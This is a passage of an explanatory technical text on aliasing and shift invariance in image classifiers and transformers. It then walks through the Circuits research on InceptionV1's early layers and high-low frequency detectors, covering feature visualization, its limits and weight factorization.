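| Blur with [1, 2, 1]/4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Blur, then keep every second pixel | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Without the blur, a one-pixel shift can turn an all-white row into an all-black one, an effect called aliasing. Keeping every second pixel doubles the angle ω that a wave advances between samples. The fastest wave, at ω = π, then advances a full turn and looks like a constant, whose value depends on where the sampling grid falls. To avoid aliasing, the sampling theorem requires at least two samples per cycle of the fastest wave present. Undersampling also makes a wheel on film appear to spin backwards.

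The kernel [1, 2, 1]/4 removes exactly this wave and leaves the average brightness of 0.5. Low-pass filtering thus protects equivariance, but only partly for slightly slower waves. At ω = 3π/4, which is still too fast for the coarser grid, 15% of the wave's amplitude remains.

Blurring makes the striped row look the same as a uniform grey one. A network can keep the distinction by measuring fine detail before it blurs. The high-pass kernel [−1, 2, −1]/4 followed by ReLU turns the striped row into 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, which blurring makes 0.25 everywhere, while a grey row gives 0. The stripes can therefore still be detected after subsampling, wherever the grid falls, though their exact position is lost.

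Strides multiply from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor of the classifier InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so exact equivariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. By the layers that contain its high-low frequency detectors, InceptionV1 has reduced an image from 224 pixels to 28 positions per side, a factor of eight, so equivariance is exact for only one shift in 64. The error for the other shifts depends on how much fine variation the maps contain before each stride.

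### One-pixel shifts in trained classifiers

Azulay and Weiss measured the loss of invariance in six pretrained networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one procedure they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's input size and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it in a black frame and moved it by one pixel. One variant of this filled the frame with colours extrapolated from the photograph, and another enlarged the photograph by a pixel instead of moving it. People can barely tell the two images in each pair apart.

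The networks' first guess changed for up to 30% of the images, even though nobody had searched for shifts that would fool the networks. The result depended heavily on the procedure. One version of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, changed its answer for 14% of the crops and 29% of the framed photographs. A version from a different software library changed its answer for 6% and 20%.

Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the responses of intermediate layers to find where invariance disappears. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the answers from classifiers trained on early layers, and this share rose with depth.

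Training on random crops had not fixed this, which they attributed to how people take photographs. A Tibetan terrier's face, for example, tends to be in the middle of the picture and at a similar size. A network can label such pictures correctly even if it has learned to tolerate shifts only in typical pictures. Consistent with this, one-pixel shifts almost never changed the answer for photographs that resembled the training set, but changed it for nearly 30% of the least typical ones. This also explains why the framed photographs did worse than the crops, and it makes the 30% figure a poor estimate for ordinary use.

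To check the role of stride, Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. Shifting the image never changed its predictions, and its accuracy of about 80% matched that of a similar network with subsampling. For larger images, leaving out the strides takes far more memory and computation.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, kept the strides and added the missing low-pass filter. Engineers had preferred max pooling to average pooling because it classified better, although it lacks the blur that averaging provides. Zhang showed that max pooling and blurring can be combined. Max pooling with a stride of 2 takes the maximum at every position and then discards every second result, so the blur can be applied between these two steps.

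Ordinary max pooling over pairs turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row is shifted by one pixel, the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. If the maximum is instead taken at every position and blurred with [1, 2, 1]/4 before subsampling, the two outputs are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ, but by much less. For a convolution with stride, Zhang computes the convolution and ReLU at every position, blurs, and only then subsamples.

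On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often a network gave two shifted crops of a photograph the same label. A five-pixel blur raised this consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% in ResNet-50 and from 78.2% to 82.5% in AlexNet. ResNet-50's accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring removes information. Zhang interprets the blur as a helpful constraint on training. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted examples, a seven-pixel blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. When Zhang let the blur's weights change during training, accuracy stayed about the same but consistency fell, because the training objective does not directly include consistency.

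For ResNet-50, the blur removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks in a later revision of their paper and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers for small framed photographs, which they attribute to the ReLU. Suppose a single pixel is lit, and the network blurs the row with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] and keeps every second value. The result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the pixel's position. Both add up to 8, so without a ReLU, an average over positions would be invariant. But a ReLU unit with a bias of −5 returns zero everywhere in the first case and a positive value in the second. No blur can rule this out, because the outcome depends on the learned weights and biases.

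*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) addresses both problems. It reports more high-frequency energy in deeper feature maps, so it uses stronger blurs there and an activation function with a built-in low-pass filter.

### The effect of zero padding

Even without stride, a network can lose shift equivariance at the edges of the image. A kernel centred on an outermost pixel needs values from beyond the edge, and most networks supply zeros. If we apply [−1, 2, −1]/4 to the uniform row 1, 1, 1, 1 with zeros on either side, the output is 0.25, 0, 0, 0.25, so the filter responds at the edges even though the row is uniform. With 3 × 3 kernels, each further layer carries this signal one position inwards, so units some way from the edge can respond differently depending on their position.

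Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, describe how small differences at the borders of two shifted crops grow and spread from layer to layer until invariance is lost across the whole image. Adding a wide margin of zeros around the image helps but takes more memory and computation. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) used more padding in its blurring layers to make a measure of image similarity less sensitive to shifts. In experiments, researchers often let the image wrap around instead, as in the rows of pixels above. This isolates the effect of stride, but it doesn't reproduce a real camera movement, which brings new content into view at one side.

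### Exact remedies

Chaman and Dokmanić removed the dependence on a fixed grid. Subsampling a row by 2 can keep either the even pixels or the odd ones, and a one-pixel shift swaps the two results. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes both and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares. It keeps 1, 1 from both 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. An image has four such grids, and the method makes one choice for all channels together.

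Later layers then receive the same map, at most shifted, so ReLU cannot amplify any difference. With wrap-around shifts and padding, Chaman and Dokmanić report identical labels for every shift on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without loss of accuracy. The labels agree even before training. But the method does not remove aliasing, and its output for the striped row is the same as for a row of solid white. A network can give the same label under every shift and still fail to distinguish fine detail from a smooth area. Chaman and Dokmanić suggest adding a slight blur to improve accuracy.

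Adaptive sampling also cannot correct a half-pixel shift, because it only chooses among existing pixels. Alias-free networks address this by treating each map as samples of a smooth, continuous pattern. The difficulty is again ReLU, whose sharp corner creates arbitrarily high frequencies. An alias-free layer computes the map on a finer grid, applies the nonlinear function there, filters out frequencies too high for the original grid to represent, and then downsamples to that grid.

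This works perfectly if the function is a polynomial. For example, squaring a wave gives cos² ωn = (1 + cos 2ωn)/2, which only doubles the frequency, so a grid twice as fine can represent the result. No finite grid is fine enough for ReLU. In 2021, Tero Karras and colleagues used such layers with ordinary nonlinear functions in image generators. In 2023, Hagay Michaeli, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry used polynomials to build an alias-free classifier.

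### Current vision models

Most widely used vision models still subsample in the ordinary way. Many of them are now vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and compare them through attention. Cutting and encoding patches of that size amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. Many transformers add a code for each patch's absolute position, which also breaks equivariance.

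Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, applied both exact remedies to a transformer. For the alias-free version, they replaced the single large stride with several small ones, each preceded by a filter, and used a form of attention that compares channels instead of positions. Each comparison sums over the whole image, so shifts don't change it. The table shows the results on ImageNet for a model of 26 million parameters, with wrap-around shifts.

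| Version | Accuracy | Same label, whole-pixel shift | Same label, half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free model is close to fully invariant and loses almost no accuracy, but it takes seven times as long to train. Michaeli and Soudry attribute this mainly to the filtering steps, which run slowly on current graphics processors. The invariance is not exact because they kept a standard smooth activation function, after finding that polynomials reduced accuracy considerably.

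Larger training sets might make such designs unnecessary. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this idea on DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels on a very large collection of images, and OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images. They shifted a crop by one pixel within a larger photograph to mimic a slight camera movement. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 2.4% of the images and ResNet-50's for 5.5%. With the worst one-pixel shift for each image, the figures rose to 6.5% and 13.5%.

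Their much higher headline figure comes from another test. They used each model's responses to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and the worst one-pixel shift changed the match for 38% of the images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. This test is strict, because several pictures of the same kind of object can be almost equally similar, but it does show that the responses change even when the label doesn't. ConvNeXt-L, an ordinary convolutional network, was slightly more stable than DINOv2 on both tests, so the largest training sets gave no clear advantage. The alias-free convolutional classifier was by far the most stable, with a changed match for 10% of the images, but its accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% for DINOv2.

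Newer remedies don't change the trained model. Shifman and Weiss score every possible crop of a photograph with a fixed formula and pass only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest. This reduced DINOv2's changed matches from 38% to about 5%, but also lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) runs a model several times with the patch grid at different offsets, realigns the outputs and averages them. This method is meant for tasks that need a prediction at every pixel, and its running time grows with the number of offsets.

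## How InceptionV1's first layers separate high from low frequencies, 2020

Researchers had learned little from pictures of the kernels in AlexNet's later layers. In March 2020, a group at OpenAI began to publish a unit-by-unit study of InceptionV1, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared their plan to the first use of microscopes in biology. They argued that most units respond to something understandable, and that once people know what the units respond to, they can read simple algorithms from the weights between them. They called these claims speculative, but they had spent thousands of hours studying individual units.

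The Circuits project began with the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers, 320 of which are in the first three. Chris Olah spent at least a little time on every unit, and the group sorted them into families that respond to similar patterns. They suspected that some families reflect real divisions in the network and that others are only convenient labels. They wrote articles about a few families but spent only a few minutes on many other units.

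| Layer | Units | Kernel | Receptive field | What the units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 pixels | Edges, stripes, colour borders |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1 × 1 | 11 × 11 pixels | Similar patterns, with more tolerance of position |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3 × 3 | 19 × 19 pixels | Lines, tiny curves, textures, colours |

The receptive field grows between conv2d0 and conv2d1, even though the second kernel covers a single position, because a max-pooling step lies between them.

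### Three ways to study a unit

Feature visualization creates an image that strongly activates a unit. It starts from random noise x and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's response a(x). It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the response,

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) makes the main argument for the method, that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. A single image can still mislead. For one unit in a later layer, mixed4a, the method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from one another, some showed fur without eyes. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

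Without further constraints, the method mostly produces noise full of fine patterns that do not occur in photographs. Strides and pooling seem to contribute by creating checkerboard patterns in the gradient ∂a/∂x. One remedy is to blur the image after each step, but this also suppresses edges and other real fine detail, so a visualization could make a unit seem to prefer lower frequencies than it does. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

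The second way is to run a large set of photographs through the network and collect those that activate the unit most. These dataset examples show what the unit responds to in practice, but not which part of each picture matters. For instance, an automatic method that labels units by correlation matched one mixed3b unit to cats, although the unit appears to respond to whiskers pointing left.

The third way is to read the weights, whose signs show which earlier units raise a unit's response and which lower it. Beyond conv2d0, this reading can be no more accurate than the interpretation of the previous layer.

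*Zoom In* lists four further tests: drawing synthetic images, rotating photographs and watching the response pass to another unit, examining how later layers use a unit, and writing the weights of a replacement by hand. Researchers never ran the full set of tests on most units in the survey.

Some units have no simple description. Olah and colleagues describe one in a later layer that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such units polysemantic and suspect that the network spreads features over several units so that it can represent more features than it has units.

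### How far to trust the visualizations

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether visualizations help people predict what a unit does. Participants saw reference images for an InceptionV1 unit and had to decide which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than other participants, and units that looked especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

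The visualizations contain information about the units, but ordinary photographs contain more. Both figures are probably close to the best possible, because Borowski and colleagues chose the new photographs from the extremes of the response range. People might do much worse with photographs that activate a unit moderately.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested the supposed advantage of feature visualization, that it shows what causes a unit to respond. Participants predicted how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's response. They were correct 68% of the time with visualizations and 60% without any. Simpler alternatives, such as photographs, helped about as much.

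Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show arbitrary pictures, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They also compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 responds to a visualization of each class, such as cats, and to photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activity differed about as much as it does between photographs of two unrelated classes.

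That comparison used only units in the last layer, whose visualizations could differ from photographs in their fine detail and still show a cat. It is weaker evidence about a unit in conv2d2, which is only three convolutions away from the pixels. But their mathematical argument applies to early units too. A visualization approximates the image that maximizes a unit's response, and many different functions peak at the same image.

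Two kernels from the first section illustrate this. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, [1, 2, 1]/4 and [1, 1, 1]/3 both give their highest response, 1, to a white window and their lowest, 0, to a black one, so perfect visualizations of the two would be identical. Yet the first kernel removes the fastest wave and the second does not. The visualizations would miss this difference in frequency response, which is clear from the weights.

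Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations are suitable for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and recommend combining them with other methods, as the Circuits researchers had already done. The Circuits researchers compared a visualization to a variable name in a computer program, which is easier to remember than a number but does not specify everything the variable does.

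More recent work casts doubt on visualizing single units. In a small pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had the language model GPT-5.4 rate sets of images generated for 100 random neurons and 100 features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The neurons scored 2.24 out of 4 on average, with a success rate of 28%, and the autoencoder's features scored substantially higher. These ratings measure how coherent the images look, not whether they describe a unit correctly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every unit in a layer has a clear meaning.

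### Gabor and colour-contrast filters in conv2d0

Most conv2d0 units are Gabor filters or colour-contrast filters, as in the first layer of every vision network the project examined. A colour-contrast filter responds to a border between one colour and its near opposite, such as blue on the left and yellow on the right. The filter for that border has positive blue weights on the left and negative ones on the right, while its red and green weights have the opposite signs. If these weights balance, the filter does not respond to a border between light and dark grey.

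InceptionV1's filters are messier than those of other networks. The Circuits researchers suspect that training corrections became too weak by the time they reached the first layer, since the network was designed before techniques such as batch normalization made deep networks easier to train.

Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are the same except for their signs, like [−1, 2, −1] and [1, −2, 1]. This looks redundant, because the second output is just the first multiplied by −1. The ReLU makes both useful. For a grating of phase φ, a filter's output is A cos φ, as in the energy model, and the ReLU sets it to zero for half of all phases. The partner's output is −A cos φ, so it responds in exactly the other half. Together the two units preserve the original value, since

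x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Adelson and Bergen had described the same arrangement for simple cells.

### Complex Gabor units in conv2d1

A 1 × 1 convolution cannot compare neighbouring positions. Each conv2d1 unit only combines the 64 values at one position. This is enough to remove polarity, the distinction between an edge with its light side on the left and one with its light side on the right. If a unit gives both members of an opposite pair a weight of 1, the sum is

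ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The two edges now produce the same response. But |x| is still zero when the grating's phase is 90°, so the unit also needs a second pair with stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle from the first. The table labels the first pair even (symmetric) and the second odd (antisymmetric), and lists the responses as multiples of A.

| Phase φ | One filter after ReLU | Even pair | Odd pair | Both pairs |
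|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum of both pairs is A(|cos φ| + |sin φ|). Its square is A²(1 + |sin 2φ|), so the sum lies between A and √2 A (about 1.41A). Its average over all phases is 4A/π (about 1.27A), so the sum ranges from about 21% below its average to about 11% above it.

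The invariance to phase is therefore approximate. The energy model achieves exact invariance by squaring the responses, which a ReLU layer does not do. Adding more filters can bring the layer closer to exact invariance. With four pairs of filters whose phases are 45° apart, the highest response is only 8% above the lowest.

The Circuits researchers call such units complex Gabor units, after complex cells. In InceptionV1, a complex Gabor unit has positive weights from several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including opposite pairs. It responds similarly to an edge regardless of which side is dark or the edge's exact position. The calculation above is idealized, because the real weights are unequal and the filters do not form perfect pairs. It also leaves out the max pooling between the two layers, which adds some tolerance to shifts in position.

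A complex Gabor unit's response still depends on orientation, frequency and contrast. The response does not cancel out over a patch of fine stripes, so a later unit can add up such responses over an area to measure the amount of fine detail there, much as the texture models of the 1980s did.

Other units in conv2d1 respond to lower frequencies, to colour contrast with more tolerance of position, or to stripes over a wider range of orientations.

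### Lines and textures in conv2d2

The third layer has a 3 × 3 kernel, so it can compare neighbouring positions. About a quarter of its units respond more strongly to one longer line than to a patch of stripes. Others respond to tiny curves or corners, and one responds to a very small circle. Texture units also become common. Some respond to fine, high-frequency texture and others to smooth, low-frequency regions. Hatch units respond to patterns like the crossed strokes of a pen drawing.

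The same inputs can produce either a line unit or a texture unit. Suppose, for example, that a complex Gabor unit for vertical edges responds with 1 wherever it finds an edge and 0 elsewhere. Each row of its 3 × 3 map is then 0, 1, 0 for a single vertical line and 1, 1, 1 for a patch of vertical stripes.

| Weights in each row | Bias | Single line | Patch of stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 2, −1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
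| 1, 1, 1 | −4 | 0 | 5 |

The negative weights in the first kernel suppress the response when stripes continue on either side. The second kernel has positive weights everywhere, and a negative bias prevents a single line from activating the unit. If the unit also had positive weights from complex Gabor units at other angles, it would respond to fine texture in roughly any direction.

With only positive weights from low-frequency filters, a low-frequency unit would also respond to sharp edges, which contain both low and high frequencies. Negative weights from high-frequency filters can prevent this. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, found signs of such inhibition in the second layer of AlexNet. They showed the network 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. One unit responded negatively to every sharp shape. Its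 response rose as the blur increased, peaked at a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of four pixels, and fell almost to zero at the strongest blur.

The photographs that most strongly activated this unit contained blurred backgrounds, and those that most strongly suppressed it contained regular fine texture. Of the 256 units in the layer, 28% responded best at an intermediate level of blur. Entezari and Bair took this as evidence that inhibition from high-frequency filters is common in the layer. But one of these units responded mainly to gradual shading on rounded surfaces, so not all of them detect blur itself.

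A few conv2d2 units respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive fields. Entezari and Bair found the same kind of unit in AlexNet by looking at the photographs that activated each second-layer unit most strongly and most weakly. They judged that 36 of the 256 units responded mainly to a border between sharp and blurred regions, and that another 16 did so as a secondary preference. These counts are subjective, and a difference in brightness may also have contributed to the response of at least one unit. But they come from a different network and from researchers who started with a question about macaque neurons. In InceptionV1, the clearest examples appear one layer after conv2d2, in mixed3a, where *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists fifteen.

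### Why training favours some frequencies

InceptionV1's designers did not specify which frequencies it should use. In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) attribute a network's sensitivity to different frequencies to the photographs used in training. Their theory covers a simplified network without ReLU, in which the total gain at each frequency, v, is the product of the layers' gains.

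Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on the sum of the squared weights. For a single layer trained to minimize squared error, the best gain at each frequency is approximately

v = v₀ · τ / (τ + λ)

where v₀ is the gain that would fit the data best without the penalty, and τ is the variance of that frequency across the training images. If λ is 1, a frequency with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its gain, while one with a variance of 1/9 keeps only 10%. In natural photographs the variance falls steadily as frequency rises, so the penalty shrinks the gain at high frequencies most.

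Depth strengthens this effect. The penalty for a total gain of v across L layers is smallest when the layers share the gain equally, and it then equals L|v|^(2/L). With one layer, the penalty for a gain of 0.1 is 1% of the penalty for a gain of 1. With two layers it is 10%, and with four layers 32%. Because small gains are penalized relatively more as depth increases, a deep network is pushed more strongly to drop weak frequencies altogether.

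To test the theory on networks with ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues measured how much a network's output changes when they add a faint wave to the image. Networks trained on ordinary photographs were generally most sensitive to low frequencies. Removing the low frequencies from the training photographs made the networks relatively more sensitive to the frequencies that remained. Stronger weight decay made the networks' sensitivity match the frequencies in the photographs more closely, and so did greater depth in the simplest networks.

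The second experiment is more convincing because it changes the photographs while keeping the architecture fixed. But the theory does not explain why the networks kept some sensitivity to the lowest frequencies, which the filtered photographs did not contain. Godfrey and colleagues think the most likely reasons are ReLU, small kernels and pooling. The predictions could also fail in networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and in networks trained to compare images rather than label them.

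Even where the theory works, it explains which frequencies the whole network emphasizes rather than what each unit does. A network in which every filter had the same low-pass response would fit the theory as well as one with separate high-frequency and low-frequency units. Sparse coding gives one reason for separate filters, since a few localized patterns can describe a patch of a photograph compactly. The Circuits researchers suggest another reason, that training creates a feature only if later layers can use it to reduce errors. In their view, mixed3a detects texture borders because units in mixed3b use them to detect object boundaries. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the trained weights and did not test it with an experiment on training.

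### The frequencies a whole classifier uses

A network can contain units that each respond to a narrow band of frequencies and still depend, as a whole, on a very wide range. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured this range for 14 people and 76 networks. They added noise from one frequency band at a time to low-contrast grey photographs and found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50% on a 16-category task. Noise reduces accuracy most in the bands that a person or network relies on.

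People relied on a frequency band one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands ranged from 2.3 octaves in a vision transformer to almost 6 in a ResNet-50 trained on images altered to cause mistakes (adversarial training). Noise at very high or very low frequencies therefore disrupted the networks but not the people.

By comparison, a Gabor filter whose σ is half of λ has a bandwidth of about 1.1 octaves at half its peak response. This is close to the human figure, although the two measurements are not strictly equivalent. A network with a first layer full of such filters could still use a band of four octaves, because its later layers combine filters tuned to different frequencies. The width of the band that a classifier uses is therefore weak evidence of how selective its units are.

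Subramanian and colleagues also found that networks with narrower bands tended to rely more on an object's shape than on its texture. Differences in bandwidth accounted for 29% of the variation in this preference. The networks differed in many other ways too, so it isn't clear that narrowing the band would change the preference.

In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang removed frequencies instead of adding noise. They divided the spectrum, excluding average brightness, into bands with equal shares of the images' energy and measured how much accuracy fell when they deleted each band. The third and fourth of five bands mattered most for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, while lower bands mattered more for larger photographs of animals. The type of network slightly changed the size of the effect but hardly changed its pattern, and depth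 had little influence.

Both this study and Godfrey and colleagues' experiments point to the training images as the main source of a network's frequency preferences. They seem to disagree about which frequencies matter most because they measure different things. Adding a faint wave of fixed strength shows how strongly the network reacts to a frequency, whereas deleting a band shows how much the network depends on what photographs contain in that band. When Abello and colleagues divided the loss of accuracy by the amount of change to the pixels, the ratio was highest for the middle and higher frequencies in every dataset. They suggest calling this a mid-frequency bias rather than the high-frequency bias that earlier researchers had reported.

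## The circuit of the high-low frequency detectors, 2020–2021

Fifteen of the 256 units in mixed3a, the fourth layer of InceptionV1, respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Curve detectors are a natural guess for a vision network because neuroscientists had already found them in animals. The Circuits researchers had not expected high-low frequency detectors, and Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that these units confused them at first. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three colleagues then described the family in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. The units were a good test of the worry that researchers studying networks unit by unit might only understand features they could have guessed in advance.

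### Three tests of what the units detect

Schubert and colleagues began with feature visualization, which produced images with a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, at a different angle for each unit. A single image may not show everything a unit responds to, as with the fur unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads. So they also generated several images at once for unit 136, rewarding differences between them. Every image showed the contrast in frequency. Other patterns appeared along the images' borders, but probably in a region with little effect on the unit.

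Next they looked for the places in ImageNet photographs where unit 136 responded most strongly. Many of the crops show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others show fine detail that has nothing to do with focus, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The unit seems to respond to a difference in detail whatever causes it.

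The third test used synthetic images with a fine pattern on one half and a coarse pattern on the other. The researchers independently rotated the border through the full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, since they did not know in advance how large the difference had to be. Plotting a unit's response against such a property gives a tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience. Each detector responded only to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360°.

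High-low frequency detectors must cover all 360° of orientation because turning a high-low border by 180° swaps its fine and smooth sides, whereas a plain line looks the same after half a turn.

The synthetic images contain no recognisable objects, so the units cannot be responding to birds or microphones themselves. But the images all have a border between two frequencies, so the test does not show how strongly the units would respond to an ordinary border between two colours or two levels of brightness.

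### Where the preferred orientation comes from

Each detector prefers one orientation, and Schubert and colleagues considered two ways in which the earlier layers might produce that preference.

One hypothesis, called equivariant→equivariant, is that conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a, already has units that respond to a change of frequency in a particular direction. The mixed3a units would then refine these responses or, in the extreme case, copy them. InceptionV1's larger curve detectors work similarly, taking their main inputs from smaller curve detectors of matching orientation.

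Under the invariant→equivariant hypothesis, conv2d2 has only units that respond to fine texture or to smoothness, at any angle. The orientation then comes from where in the window these units excite the detector and where they inhibit it.

The two hypotheses predict different weights. If the detectors inherit their orientation from their inputs, a detector for vertical borders and one for horizontal borders should have different inputs. The weights from a conv2d2 unit that already detects vertical borders should be positive in a stripe down the middle of the window, because the border could pass through any point on that stripe. If the orientation comes from how the weights are arranged, all the detectors should share the same inputs, and only the layout of the weights should rotate from one detector to another.

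The weights from one conv2d2 unit to one of these detectors form a 3 × 3 grid. In most of the grids for unit 110, the weights are either positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. The other detectors have the same two kinds of grid, rotated to other angles.

To the researchers' surprise, the conv2d2 units fell into the same two groups for every detector. One group responds to generally high-frequency textures and the other to generally low-frequency textures. The invariant→equivariant hypothesis predicts this pattern.

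The researchers also noticed that the weights in each column roughly follow the pattern 1, 2, 1, as in a Sobel filter. A Sobel filter detects edges by subtracting one side of a 3 × 3 window from the other, and it smooths along the edge with the low-pass kernel [1, 2, 1]. It compares brightness on the two sides, whereas a high-low frequency detector compares amounts of texture. The path from pixels to detector therefore resembles the filter-rectify-filter models that vision scientists used in the 1980s, although nobody designed it.

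In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues call this probably the simplest kind of equivariant circuit. Under the weight rule for group convolutions, rotating the detector only rotates its grid of weights, because rotation doesn't change the unoriented input units. They caution that a family like this may not be exactly equivariant. One of its units may be wired slightly differently, and describing the family as a single rotating pattern would leave out that difference.

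### Factorizing the weights

Anyone who sorts a few strong weights by eye may see groups that do not exist. Schubert and colleagues therefore used non-negative matrix factorization, which summarises a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns.

Write W[o, p, c] for the weight from conv2d2 channel c, at position p in the window, to detector o. The study shows the result for six detectors. With nine positions each and 192 input channels, they have 6 · 9 · 192 = 10,368 weights. We can arrange these in a table with one row for each position of each detector and one column for each channel. After choosing the number of patterns, here two, a computer looks for the numbers that make the following approximation as close as possible:

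W[o, p, c] ≈ S₁[o, p] · C₁[c] + S₂[o, p] · C₂[c]

The channel lists C₁ and C₂ show how strongly each conv2d2 unit belongs to each group, and all six detectors share them. The layouts S₁ and S₂ give the sign and strength of each group's influence at every position in every detector's window. The lists and layouts contain 492 numbers in total, so they can closely match 10,368 weights only if the weights have a simple structure.

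Ordinary non-negative factorization requires both the lists of channels and the layouts to be non-negative. The one-sided version used in this study requires this only of the lists. A conv2d2 unit can therefore belong to a group strongly, weakly or not at all, and the group can excite the detector in one place and inhibit it in another.

A small example with four channels and two positions shows the result.

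| | Texture unit A | Texture unit B | Smooth unit A | Smooth unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the left | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Weights on the right | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| First list, C₁ | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second list, C₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The layout for the first list is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the layout for the second is the reverse. Multiplying each list by its layout and adding the results reproduces all eight weights exactly. For example, the weight for smooth unit A on the right is −1 · 0 + 1 · 2 = 2.

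For the real detectors, the researchers call the two groups the HF-factor (high frequency) and the LF-factor (low frequency). They repeated the factorization with conv2d1, one layer earlier. The table shows the five largest entries in each list of channels.

| Factor | Largest entries, conv2d2 | Largest entries, conv2d1 |
|---|---|---|
| HF-factor | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
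| LF-factor | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

No single unit accounts for either factor. The fifth unit in the conv2d2 list contributes about 60% as much as the first to the HF-factor and 77% as much to the LF-factor. Doubling the numbers in a list and halving those in its layout leaves their product unchanged, so the larger numbers in the HF rows are not evidence that high frequencies matter more to the detectors.

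The two factors have nearly opposite layouts. Where the LF-factor excites a detector, the HF-factor inhibits it, and vice versa. This partly explains why the method found two groups. In the small example, a single list with mixed signs (3, 2, −2, −1) could have reproduced the weights, but the method does not allow negative entries in a list, so it has to split this one into two lists with opposite layouts.

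Two other findings are more informative. The same two lists fit detectors with different orientations, and they separate the channels by frequency, although the method receives only the weights, not what the channels detect. The study does not report how much of the variation in the weights the two factors reproduce.

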